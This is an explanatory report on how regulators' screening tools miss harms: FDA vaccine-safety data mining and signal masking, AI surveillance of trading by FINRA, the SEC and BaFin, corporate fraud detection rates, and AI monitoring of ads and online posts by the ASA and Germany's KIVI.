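| MGPS | 74 | 7 |
| RGPS | 467 | 74 |
| PRR | 3,695 | 1,492 |

The 393 events are statistical associations, and DuMouchel and colleagues wrote that none of the associations implies causation, so they can't be counted as side effects that MGPS missed. They only conjectured that masking explains the gap between MGPS and RGPS. PRR flagged eight times as many events as RGPS, and presumably most of PRR's flags were false alarms. The comparison treated all COVID-19 vaccines as one product and left out the adjustment for year. The FDA's version included that adjustment and probably hid more signals.

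The 20 most strongly masked events in the manuscript include pneumonia, sepsis and seizures, but also a negative flu test and three kinds of mistake in giving the vaccine, such as using too small a dose. Only two of the 20, acute inflammation of the gallbladder and numb chin syndrome (10 reports each), had a lower bound above 2 after unmasking. The other 18 would still not have triggered an alert under the FDA's usual threshold. According to the manuscript, scores of this size would not normally call for immediate action.

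This list differs from Szarfman's 49 examples, which came from an earlier analysis, but it shows that an unmasked association isn't necessarily an alert the FDA would otherwise have seen. DuMouchel's April results, for example, highlighted associations with a lower bound above 1 rather than 2. Some of the extra signals in such a list come from correcting for masking, and others only from the lower threshold.

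Wiseman, a critic of the FDA's oversight who testified at Johnson's hearing, makes a more direct comparison between the FDA's results and those of a 2022 study in *Drug Safety* by DuMouchel, Szarfman and others. The study examined seven events for three vaccines, or 21 combinations, and found signals for eight of them even before correcting for masking. The FDA found only one of those eight. But the study used reports from around the world and a threshold of 1, whereas the FDA used US reports and a threshold of 2, so masking may explain only part of the gap. Wiseman also estimates that masking may have hidden hundreds of signals. That is plausible if a signal means any statistical association, but such a count is a poor guide to the number of side effects.

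The CDC was also supposed to calculate PRRs, a method that should have suffered less from masking. In the analyses it later released, the CDC combined Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines and compared them with vaccines for other diseases. According to Wiseman, CDC officials considered this work "basically redundant" because the FDA was already using MGPS. If they meant that MGPS would find every pattern the simpler method could, they were mistaken.

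Officials were sometimes also reassured when there was no alert. In November 2022, a CDC doctor preparing to discuss a patient who had developed a rare nerve disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine asked for the FDA's latest results. The doctor explained that "it could be nice to say" the disorder had not signalled in VAERS, but the FDA's own slides warned against this reasoning. In 2023, the CDC wanted to use the method in a paper on tinnitus. Judy Maro, an outside researcher, wrote that it would be "mostly useless" for drawing conclusions about COVID-19 vaccines because there were so few other reports to compare them with.

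FDA staff tried to disclose the problem in a September 2021 draft paper, writing that the method could plausibly miss associations with the mRNA vaccines. The preprint included a similar warning, but the version in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* omitted both the warning and the data mining results, according to Wiseman. The 2024 tinnitus paper included a warning.

### Did it miss real harms?

Showing that masking hid a harm requires showing that the vaccine caused the harm and that nobody already knew about it. The broadest independent review of causation is *Evidence Review of the Adverse Effects of COVID-19 Vaccination and Intramuscular Vaccine Administration* (2024), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The last column of the table gives its conclusions.

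| Event | Detection by other means | Does the vaccine cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis | Israel, early 2021 | Yes, for both mRNA vaccines |
| Clots with low platelets | Individual US reports, leading to a pause in April 2021 | Probably, for Janssen's |
| Bell's palsy | More cases among vaccinated people in the mRNA trials, 2020 | Probably not, for the mRNA vaccines |
| Heart attack | US population data, by May 2021 | Probably not, for the mRNA vaccines |
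| Ischaemic stroke | Vaccine Safety Datalink, announced January 2023 | Probably not, for Pfizer's |
| Clots in the lungs | FDA monitoring of Medicare patients, 2021 | Not enough evidence |
| Sudden death | Not clearly detected | Not enough evidence |

Other systems or people had noticed most of these events, and further research didn't confirm several of them. Bell's palsy and heart attacks show why a statistical signal isn't proof of harm. But the events in the uncertain rows can't be ruled out as harms, because "not enough evidence" isn't evidence of safety. Sudden death is especially hard to study because there may be no symptoms or tests before it.

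The regulator caught the clotting disorder, even if the algorithm was slow to find it. The combination of unusual clots and low platelets is so distinctive that doctors recognised it from a handful of cases, without needing a statistical method. The US paused Janssen's vaccine after six reports. This works only for events that doctors would recognise as strange, so six extra heart attacks in 70-year-olds would go unnoticed.

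The Vaccine Safety Datalink detected a stroke signal among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated booster. The Office of Senator Ron Johnson says that investigations continued until at least September 2025. Wiseman says that the CDC's PRR analysis had already found a stroke signal by July 2022, although officials later said there were no excess stroke reports in VAERS. If Wiseman is right, the PRR finding contradicted the reassurance that officials drew from another method, but it still doesn't show that the vaccine causes strokes.

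The myocarditis case is the strongest evidence that masking may have delayed the discovery of a real harm. Wiseman gives these dates, using the 2022 *Drug Safety* study to work out when each alert could have come.

| Date in 2021 | What happened or could have happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Alert for Moderna's vaccine, with correction for masking and a lower threshold |
| 18 February | Alert for Moderna's vaccine, with correction for masking |
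| 28 February | Israel requests information about myocarditis |
| 5 March | Alert for Pfizer's vaccine, with correction for masking and a lower threshold |
| 17 May | CDC advisers hear that myocarditis rates do not differ from the expected baseline |
| 27 May | US officials announce a signal |
| 28 May | Alert for Pfizer's vaccine, with correction for masking |

Correcting for masking might have raised an alert for Moderna's vaccine 14 weeks before the US announcement, but for Pfizer's it would have raised one a day after. An earlier alert for Pfizer's would also have required a lower threshold, which would have brought more false alarms. So masking seems to have mattered for Moderna's vaccine, while the high threshold may have mattered more for Pfizer's.

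These dates are reconstructed and could be somewhat too early, because VAERS had a backlog in spring 2021 and analysts at the time may not have had every report that was available later. An alert would only have started an investigation, but one for Moderna's vaccine on 18 February, followed ten days later by a question from Israel about the same condition, would have been hard to ignore.

*Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) describes a recent medical journal investigation that reached a similar conclusion. Other countries identified the heart problem in early 2021, but US monitoring did not link it to the vaccines. According to the journal article, officials knew their method might be missing some harmful effects.

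It's hard to know how much an earlier warning would have helped. Doctors might have recognised cases sooner, and young men might have chosen a different vaccine or waited longer between doses. The overall advice to get vaccinated might not have changed. In a February 2022 email to the FDA, Moderna cited a CDC comparison of the two mRNA vaccines in men aged 18 to 39. Per million second doses, Moderna's led to 21 more cases of myocarditis than Pfizer's but 104 fewer hospital admissions for COVID-19. Moderna had an interest in presenting the figures this way, but they illustrate why a real side effect doesn't settle whether people should take a vaccine.

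Johnson draws a much stronger conclusion from the total number of reports, including 17,619 reported deaths worldwide by about October 2021. He argues that the charts alone should have put officials on maximum alert. But if 200 million people had a normal death rate of 0.9% a year, about 35,000 of them would die in the week after a vaccination that had no effect. The number of reported deaths could therefore be consistent with a harmless vaccine. Because doctors don't report every death, it could also be consistent with a vaccine that occasionally kills people. Distinguishing between the two requires a good comparison as well as a raw count.

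The evidence supports a narrower criticism than Johnson's. The FDA relied on a method that could not work properly for the products it most needed to monitor, discouraged an expert who pointed this out, and may have learned about one real side effect later than necessary. There could also be harms that neither VAERS nor any other system has detected, but Szarfman's list doesn't show that there are.

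### Using AI to read the reports

MGPS only counts reports, but the FDA has also developed AI that analyzes their text. Its Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) uses language processing and machine learning to find duplicate reports, arrange each patient's events on a timeline and sort reports by how much useful information they contain. In March 2026, the agency launched a new reporting system, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. Neither InfoViP nor the new system removes masking, which comes from comparing products with one another.

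These tools can also cause new misses. Duplicate reports are common because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event, and counting them separately creates false alarms. But if software wrongly merges reports about two different patients, it weakens a real signal. In the earlier example of 12 reports against 2 expected, the lower bound was 2.1, just enough for an alert. One wrong merger would leave 11 reports and reduce the bound to 1.9, too low for an alert.

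Sorting reports by quality carries a similar risk. Detailed reports are more useful for deciding whether a drug caused an event, so it makes sense for busy reviewers to read them first. But the first reports of an unfamiliar side effect may be vague because the doctor didn't know what to look for. If the software ranks those reports last and nobody reads that far, reviewers can miss the side effect, just as inspectors can miss a contaminated shipment that was given a low risk score.

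A test of InfoViP should therefore measure both whether it agrees with reviewers on typical reports and how often it separates or hides the few reports that would have revealed a new side effect. Those reports are very rare in the normal stream, so the CIOMS working group's warning about test sets with too many positive cases also applies here.

Human reading of reports was the FDA's main safeguard in 2021. When officials turned down Szarfman's analysis, they argued that a weakness in the algorithm mattered less because medical officers were reading the serious reports anyway. This was a fair point as long as the officers chose what to read independently of the algorithm. If AI decides which reports they see first, or whether they see them at all, its mistakes could weaken the safeguard meant to catch what the older method misses.

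## What do financial regulators' surveillance systems miss?

Financial regulators have said much less about their tools' errors than the FDA has about its import models. None of the four market watchdogs described below appears to have published a miss rate. The best evidence on missed fraud comes from economists, who estimate that only about a third of fraud at large US companies came to light in normal times around 2000. But that estimate covers detection by anyone, including auditors and journalists, so it doesn't measure how much fraud any regulator's software misses.

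### What the systems look for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has given one of the more detailed public accounts of a surveillance system. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022) is an interview with Susan Tibbs, who ran its work on market manipulation, and C.K. Chow, who led its data scientists. FINRA processes more than 200 billion market events a day in shares, options and bonds. It looks for misconduct such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders they don't intend to carry out.

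FINRA used to rely on hand-written rules for market surveillance. By January 2022 it had converted 11 of them into eight deep-learning models, which learn from examples. Its data scientists give the models trading data in a form much like a chart, because deep learning is good at recognising images. Staff review everything the models flag.

The SEC's ARTEMIS system searches trading data for unusual patterns and relationships among traders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. SEC officials told GAO that staff use AI to look for insider trading and that experts decide whether a flagged trade deserves further investigation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that an algorithm's output can't be the sole basis for enforcement, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach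 to AI*.

Germany's regulator, BaFin, added a machine-learning model to its surveillance system, ALMA, in May 2024. BaFin trained the model on more than 1,500 records of suspicious trading its staff had examined over the previous five years, according to Compliance Praxis' *BaFin-Jahresbericht* (2025). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chose a commercial product, OneTick Surveillance, as its main system. A-Team Insight reported that the product is used to look for possible insider dealing and market manipulation, and to help staff deal with the suspicious trades that firms report. The FCA also searches websites and social media for possible scams.

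Some tools look for unusual figures in financial reports rather than suspicious trades. The regulator of US credit unions uses AI to predict the figures in their quarterly reports and flags any that fall outside the predicted range, GAO found. Staff then ask the credit union to check the figure and correct it if necessary. This is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, but it would probably miss plausible figures that a manager had invented.

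Regulators have made only vague claims about how well these systems work. BaFin's president, Mark Branson, said in June 2025 that ALMA's results had "become more accurate" since it started using AI, according to Reuters' *German financial watchdog* (2025). This could mean fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both. Accuracy can also rise while a tool misses more harmful cases, as in the earlier example of 10,000 shipments.

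False alarms get more attention than missed abuse because staff have to deal with them. The FCA's *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint* describes a three-month event where teams developed new methods using a terabyte of market data with identities disguised. Some of their models aimed to reduce false positives, which would save investigators time but wouldn't find abuse that existing tools overlook.

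Chow acknowledged that FINRA's models are hard to test, asking "how do we even know the models are working?" With the old rules, staff could compare the code with the written rule. This check showed only that the software applied the rule correctly, and a correctly applied rule can still miss most manipulation. FINRA therefore had much the same problem before it used deep learning, though the problem was easier to overlook.

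### A scheme spread over two markets

An option's value depends on the price of the share behind it, so a trader who holds options can profit by manipulating the share price. FINRA calls this mini-manipulation. An SEC report discussed it in 1978, but a FINRA official told Markets Media that FINRA uncovered few violations "for years, and years, and years". After FINRA rebuilt its surveillance systems, it received more and more alerts.

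This is probably the closest thing to a documented miss by one of these systems. Someone watching only the shares might see an ordinary price change, and someone watching only the options might see a lucky bet. But alerts aren't proven violations, and the practice may have become more common, so the rise in alerts doesn't show how much FINRA missed before.

FINRA now has more detailed data from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database to which US brokers and exchanges report their trading activity. But FINRA had to build its first models on older data, and their outputs changed when staff switched to the new data, so the team had to adjust the models.

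Statisticians call this drift, a change in the world or the data that makes a tool less accurate than it was in testing. FINRA was looking for differences because it had planned the switch, but a gradual change in how people trade would be harder to notice.

### Undetected schemes count as innocent

A model that learns to recognise market abuse also needs examples of innocent trading. Trading that nobody has questioned is the obvious source, but it includes every scheme that went unnoticed, just as the FDA's released shipments include some harmful ones.

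How much this matters depends on which schemes escaped. Suppose P(*F* | *x*) is the chance that trading with pattern *x* is abusive, and *c*(*x*) is the chance that authorities detect abuse of that kind. The chance that the records label such trading as abusive is

P(labelled abusive | *x*) = P(*F* | *x*) × *c*(*x*)

If the authorities detect one-third of every kind of abuse, the model's probabilities will be one-third of what they should be. But the model can still rank the patterns correctly, so the regulator can compensate by lowering the threshold.

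The ranking goes wrong when some kinds of abuse are easier to detect than others. Suppose that 3% of accounts with a simple pattern are abusive, and the authorities catch 60% of the abusive ones. Among accounts with a pattern spread over several markets, 6% are abusive, but the authorities catch only 5% of the abusive ones. The records will show 1.8% of the first group and 0.3% of the second as abusive. A model trained on these records would rate the simple pattern as six times as risky as the multi-market pattern, although it is half as risky.

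BaFin's training records contain only patterns that its staff had already found suspicious, so a model trained on them could miss schemes the staff hadn't noticed. FINRA sometimes had too few examples of a particular kind of manipulation, so its data scientists looked for more or constructed their own. Constructed examples can teach a model about a scheme that nobody has caught, but only if someone at FINRA has thought of it.

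### Offenders react to surveillance

A trader who learns what a regulator looks for can try something else, unlike Salmonella, which doesn't behave differently when the FDA changes its import rules. Once people know a fixed limit, they can stay just under it. Tibbs said FINRA uses models it can retrain partly because conduct changes.

For that retraining, staff review the models' alerts, discuss them with the data scientists and then add or remove examples. As with food inspections, this adds little information about cases that the models never flag, so FINRA also needs outside help. Chow said that brokers, exchanges and other regulators often send in suspicious examples, and that FINRA can now add the useful ones to the training data instead of working out how to rewrite a rule.

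When offenders adapt, a regulator can misread its own statistics. Suppose a tool flags 60 of 100 schemes one year and only 30 the next. Surveillance might have deterred half of the offenders, leaving 50 schemes, of which the tool flagged 30. Or all 100 schemes might have continued, but half of the 60 that the tool used to catch now evade it. The tool's sensitivity would be 60% in the first case and 30% in the second, but the regulator would see 30 flags in both.

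Regulators therefore have a good reason to keep their thresholds and model details secret. That reason applies less to an overall miss rate, which would tell offenders little about how to avoid a flag. However, a very high miss rate might encourage some offenders and would certainly embarrass the regulator.

Money-laundering surveillance also depends on banks to supply the data. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. That limit is public, so banks must also report smaller transactions that look suspicious. Commonwealth Bank was late in reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits made at its machines between 2012 and 2015. AUSTRAC's software could not have flagged those deposits until the reports arrived. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million for the late reports and other failures.

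### How much corporate fraud goes undetected?

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave economists an unusual chance to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

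Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, made two assumptions about these companies. One was that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The other was that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. If both are true, the exposed fraud at former Andersen clients shows how common fraud really was, and

share normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

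The paper compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so companies had started it before they could have known about the extra scrutiny. We calculated the number of cases in each group from the paper's total and final ratios.

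| Type of case | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detected by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Together, these rows suggest that 33% of such problems are normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 33% gives the paper's best-known result, that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

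The paper estimates that fraud costs US public companies 1.6% of their value each year, or $830 billion in 2021. Undetected fraud is twice as common as detected fraud but does less damage per company, so the paper's figures imply that it accounts for almost half of the total cost.

Some critics think the paper defines fraud too loosely, according to CFO Brew (2023). They have a point, since nobody proved intent in these cases, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the restatements measure misreporting, not fraud. Restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases behind the 33% estimate. The row for fraud detected by auditors also includes only seven former Andersen clients. With five, the share detected would have been 41% instead of 29%.

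The 10% figure is also debatable, because it combines the number of lawsuits with a detection rate from other kinds of cases. With the lawsuits' own rate of 47%, the figure would be about 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that 47% is too high, since an auditor who checks the accounts more carefully may still not notice price fixing, for example. This is plausible, but the result then depends partly on judgement.

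The data mostly support the assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies, despite Andersen's reputation. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, its clients were not significantly worse than other companies. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of restatements and SEC enforcement. Lawsuits were more common among the former Andersen clients, though this could be chance.

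The assumption that all fraud at Andersen's former clients came to light is surely false. About a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If some of their fraud stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than the paper's estimate of 33%. The true rate is also lower if the Enron scandal led people to look harder at other companies. It could be higher if nervous new auditors demanded restatements for borderline accounting that others would have accepted.

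Other methods also suggest that a lot of misconduct goes undetected, but their estimates differ. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models how chief executives decide whether to misstate earnings and puts the chance of detection at about 14% over five years. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) builds models from past enforcement actions, and the main one implies that 22.3% of listed companies misrepresent their finances. The studies define misconduct differently, so their results needn't match. The underlying records are also imperfect. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) uses 1,099 hand-collected SEC enforcement cases to examine biases in four popular databases.

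These figures concern company accounts, while FINRA's and BaFin's models look at trading, and the Andersen data are more than 20 years old. They therefore don't measure how well those models work, and are more useful as a warning about training data. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only 29% of securities fraud at companies with less than $750 million in assets normally led to a lawsuit, compared with 47% at larger ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. If small and large companies were equally dishonest, a model trained on lawsuits would rate the small ones as about 40% less risky.

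The SEC's own cases would provide even fewer examples. From 2001 to 2014, there were an average of 54 SEC accounting enforcement releases and 220 securities class actions a year. Some of those lawsuits were probably weak, but the SEC also lacks the budget to pursue every fraud.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

The SEC's failure to stop Bernard Madoff predates these AI tools, and better detection alone would not have prevented it. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones, until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. In 2005, one complainant, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, sent the SEC a paper titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud".

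SEC staff asked Madoff many questions but never properly checked with an independent party whether his trades were real. He had invented the trades on customers' statements, so they didn't show up in market data, and a market surveillance tool might have missed the fraud too. Software could have exposed him by comparing the statements with independent records of who owned the shares, but an examiner could have done the same by hand.

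In 2005, the SEC was already failing to investigate warnings about Madoff properly, so a flag from a screening tool would have helped only if someone had then checked the trades. Agency staff still decide which flags to pursue.

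## What do regulators' tools for online content and advertising miss?

Unlike the market watchdogs, the ASA has published an estimate of how much its software misses. In its trial on alcohol ads, a language model failed to flag about a third of the ads that might have broken the rules. Germany's media regulators use an AI tool called KIVI to look for illegal posts, but they don't appear to have published a miss rate. In April 2024, KIVI could not search Facebook or Instagram.

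### Experts read some of the ads the model passed

The ASA, the advertising industry's own regulator, says its monitoring system captures ads from social media, search engines and websites, and uses AI models to pick out those relevant to a particular topic and flag possible breaches. The system supported just over 30 projects in 2025, on subjects such as weight-loss medicines and cosmetic surgery abroad. It therefore probably checked most of the year's 60 million ads against only a few rules, if any.

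For the alcohol trial, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 ads over one month in early 2025. The model analysed the text and images of each ad and gave a reason for each flag. In one mock-up based on a real case, it flagged the slogan "Gentle on the Waistline" as an unauthorised health claim.

Experts read every ad that the model flagged and a sample of the rest. From these checks, the ASA estimated the model's hit rate at about 40% and its sensitivity at about 65%. It concluded that 96% of the ads for alcoholic drinks very likely complied with the code, 2% very likely broke it and 2% were borderline, each give or take one percentage point.

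The ASA says it reached these figures through human review and "statistical analysis", which presumably included a correction for misses, but it doesn't explain the method. If 4% of 6,000 ads had possible problems, there were about 240 such ads, of which the model flagged about 156 and missed 84. If 40% of the ads it flagged had possible problems, it flagged about 390 in total.

If experts had read only those 390, they would have found the same 156 problem ads, and the ASA might have reported 97.4% compliance. The next table shows how the true compliance rate would depend on the model's sensitivity.

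| Sensitivity | Problem ads found | Problem ads missed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 0 | 97.4% |
| 65% | 156 | 84 | 96.0% |
| 50% | 156 | 156 | 94.8% |
| 30% | 156 | 364 | 91.3% |

A high compliance rate is weak evidence that the model missed few problem ads. Even if the model had missed as many as it caught, about 95% of ads would still have been compliant.

The 65% is also uncertain because the ASA hasn't said how many unflagged ads its experts read. A margin of one percentage point would require a sample of roughly 570, which would contain only eight or nine problem ads. With a sample that size, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

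The 96% also excludes alcohol-free drinks, although the ASA's summary presents it as the overall figure. About 48% of the ads for those drinks had potential problems, nearly always because they didn't clearly state the alcohol content. Drinks sold as alcohol-free can contain up to 0.5% alcohol, which matters to people who avoid it completely. If one in 20 ads in the sample was for an alcohol-free drink, overall compliance would be about 94%.

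Finally, the trial covered only ads that companies had paid to place. It left out companies' own social media posts, which the ASA's next study found were riskier.

### Two AI steps in a row

Under Britain's advertising code, nobody who is or seems to be under 25 may play a significant role in an alcohol or gambling ad, with a few exceptions. For *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the regulator, the ASA, captured about 13,000 ads, and its software found faces in 4,841 of them. Experts then reviewed the ads that the software flagged as possibly showing someone under 30. The limit of 30 was a sensible precaution because a 24-year-old whose age the software estimated at 29 would still get a human check.

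The experts found clear breaches in 1.7% of the ads with faces (about 82) and possible breaches in 7.8% (about 378). The ASA rated the other 90.6% as unlikely to break the rules and said they showed people clearly over 25. But the experts didn't review ads in which the software judged everyone to be over 30, so those ads presumably counted as compliant by default. The ASA reported no check of these ads or of the roughly 8,000 in which the software found no face. It also didn't report the software's sensitivity, so the 90.6% figure depends on an unknown miss rate.

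Misses add up when one AI step feeds another. Suppose that 100 ads feature someone under 25. If the software finds the face in 90% of them, and then recognises 80% of those people as possibly under 30, experts will see 72 of the ads:

overall sensitivity = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

If the ASA's software flagged about 72% of clear breaches, there would be about 114 in total: the 82 identified and 32 that no expert saw. If the experts also overlooked one in ten of the breaches they reviewed, the system would catch about 65 of every 100.

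This multiplication works only if the 80% applies to faces that the software has already found. A developer who tests the two steps separately on the same 100 ads can't multiply the results, because some ads may fail both tests. Blurred faces, for example, might be difficult for both steps. The system catches 80 ads if the 10 that fail the first step are all among the 20 that would fail the second, and 70 if none of them are.

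Some breaches also can't be detected from a face. The rule covers people who are under 25 even if they look older, and the ASA found that a few brands had worked with influencers under 25. The software would probably not flag a 24-year-old who looked 35. The experts could also use clues such as clothing or a tagged university account, but only for ads that reached them.

A missed ad matters less if the regulator catches the same advertiser through another ad. Seven companies were responsible for all the clear breaches in alcohol ads, and one company for those in gambling ads. If a company ran five such ads and the software had an independent 72% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all five would be 0.2%, compared with 28% for a company with a single ad. The 0.2% estimate is too optimistic for a campaign that uses the same person throughout, because software that misjudges someone's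 age in one photo may well misjudge it in the next.

The ASA also chose to monitor popular brands, particularly those with links to youth culture, and companies that had broken the rules before. Breaches were therefore probably more common in its sample than in alcohol and gambling advertising as a whole. But the screening missed some breaches, which made them look less common than they were. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

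### Posts outside KIVI's reach

Germany's 14 media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters and online media, all use the AI screening tool KIVI. According to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*, it monitors more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day.

Officials told a committee of Lower Saxony's state parliament that KIVI mainly searches for more than 1,200 keywords that often appear with violations (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2024). They said AI then analyses the text, images, video and sound in the results and sorts suspected violations into categories such as Holocaust denial, violence and pornography. Staff review each suspected violation and pass confirmed cases to lawyers.

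Misses can add up across these two steps too. If the makers of a propaganda video avoid all the keywords, the video may never reach the AI that could have recognised its images. The Berlin government says the authorities keep the keyword list secret for this reason, in its reply to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (Eschricht, 2026), a set of questions from a politician in the right-wing opposition party AfD.

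Staff return unconfirmed suspicions to KIVI so that it can learn from them, but these are all false alarms. Nobody rates the posts that KIVI doesn't flag, so it has the same selective labels problem as the food and finance tools. Retraining could even increase misses. If staff keep dismissing flags on posts that quote Nazi slogans to criticise them, KIVI might stop flagging some posts that use the slogans in earnest, and the authorities would see only the drop in false alarms.

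KIVI also misses anything on platforms it doesn't search. In April 2024 it covered X, TikTok and YouTube, but Meta was blocking it from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, citing data protection. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the federal police's central reporting office received 36,015 reports of posts, according to figures from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. About 19% concerned Facebook or Instagram. These reports are not proven offences. The true share for Facebook and Instagram may also be higher, because the media authorities send KIVI's finds to the federal police, which raises the count for the platforms it can search.

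The Berlin reply mentions recent technical work on recognising Arabic and English, which suggests that KIVI had been weaker in those languages. It may still be weak in other languages common in Germany, such as Turkish. KIVI also searches only freely accessible pages, so it misses anything in a closed group.

Undisclosed advertising is a different problem because the evidence often isn't in the post. Whether an influencer's praise for a face cream is legal may depend on whether the maker paid for it. Christian Krebs of Lower Saxony's media authority told the committee that such ads were not KIVI's strength and that most cases came from outside complaints. But fans often don't want to get their favourite influencers into trouble. An EU-wide check found that 97% of influencers posted commercial content and only 20% consistently labelled it as advertising. Krebs thought these figures might be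 slightly too pessimistic. Even so, the authority handled only about 360 cases in 2023, many of them about missing contact details rather than advertising, so it can have covered only a small part of the problem.

### What the German figures show

KIVI had flagged 45,000 potential violations by April 2024 and about 130,840 by summer 2026, according to the Lower Saxony officials and to press reports cited in *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026). Outsiders can't calculate even a hit rate without knowing how many of these flags staff confirmed. When Eschricht asked for the number of confirmed finds by year and type of offence, the Berlin-Brandenburg authority replied that it kept no such breakdown.

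Somebody has apparently measured KIVI's performance. *Fighting unlawful content on the internet with AI-based monitoring*, a talk by Thomsen, from the company that developed KIVI, covered detection success rates for different kinds of violation, but the public summary includes no figures. Any such rates would probably be for a test set of known examples, which would leave out posts that the keyword search never found.

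The best evidence that KIVI helps comes from Germany's Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media, whose online cases rose from 99 in one two-year period to 553 in the next (Etteldorf, 2025, *Youth protection organisations report high numbers of checks and complaints*). The commission mainly credited technical tools, including KIVI, and better cooperation between authorities. If the number of violations was the same in both periods, the commission dealt with at most 18% of them in the first. But violations may also have increased, since complaints to the commission more than tripled. Either way, the increase is evidence about what the authorities used to miss, and we can learn little from it about what they miss now.

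### When experts disagree about a violation

There is no laboratory test for whether a cartoon animal in a beer ad appeals strongly to children, the way there is for lead in a pouch of applesauce. In the alcohol trial, the ASA found about as many borderline ads as clear breaches. In the under-25s study, possible breaches outnumbered clear ones by more than four to one.

The ASA's 65% sensitivity covers all ads with possible issues, so the results for clear breaches and borderline ads could be very different. Suppose the trial included equal numbers of each. A model that caught 90% of the clear breaches and 40% of the borderline ads would have a sensitivity of 65%, but so would one with those figures reversed. The first result would be much less worrying, and it is also more likely, because the ASA says the model did very well on definite rules and struggled with subjective ones.

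Even slight disagreement between experts can greatly change the estimate of misses. In the earlier calculation, the model passed about 5,600 ads, including 84 with problems. If a stricter expert also objected to just 1% of the others, apparent misses would rise by 55 and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 65% to 53%, even though the model's decisions hadn't changed. The ASA could show how much this matters by having two experts judge the same ads independently and publishing how often they disagreed.

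The difficulty is at least as great with illegal speech. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) note in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* that even experts struggle to tell illegal content from speech that is harmful but lawful. Platforms have the same trouble. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that a European appeals body found that social media companies had made the wrong decision in more than 1,700 cases. Users can appeal when a company deletes too much or too little, but the count covers only contested decisions, so it doesn't give an error rate.

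AI can also influence the people who are supposed to make the final decision. Sekwenz and colleagues asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the German law that each one broke. Some had no help, some saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong, for example by having it suggest the law against inciting crimes for a post that broke the law against hate speech. When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct law more often than those who saw a single suggestion.

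KIVI works more like the single suggestion, since it shows staff the likely category before they open a post. This helps staff, who can have violent images blurred in advance. Trained reviewers should also be harder to mislead than the participants, who were ordinary users. But if reviewers lean towards the category KIVI suggests, their ratings will make the tool look more accurate than it is, and will then be added to its training data.

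### Should regulators of speech accept more misses?

When a screening tool wrongly flags a post, a public official examines a lawful opinion, possibly along with the name of the person who expressed it. People who expect this may keep quiet, even if the official takes no action. Because a false alarm about food merely delays a shipment, there is a good argument for setting a higher threshold for speech than for food and accepting that more illegal posts will get through.

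Suppose KIVI scanned a million posts, of which 1,000 were illegal. At a high threshold, it might catch 600 of them and flag 1,000 lawful posts. At a lower threshold, it might catch 850 and flag 10,000 lawful posts. Officials would then examine 36 more lawful posts for each extra illegal one. That might be worthwhile for a credible threat of violence, but it seems excessive for a banned symbol on an account with no followers.

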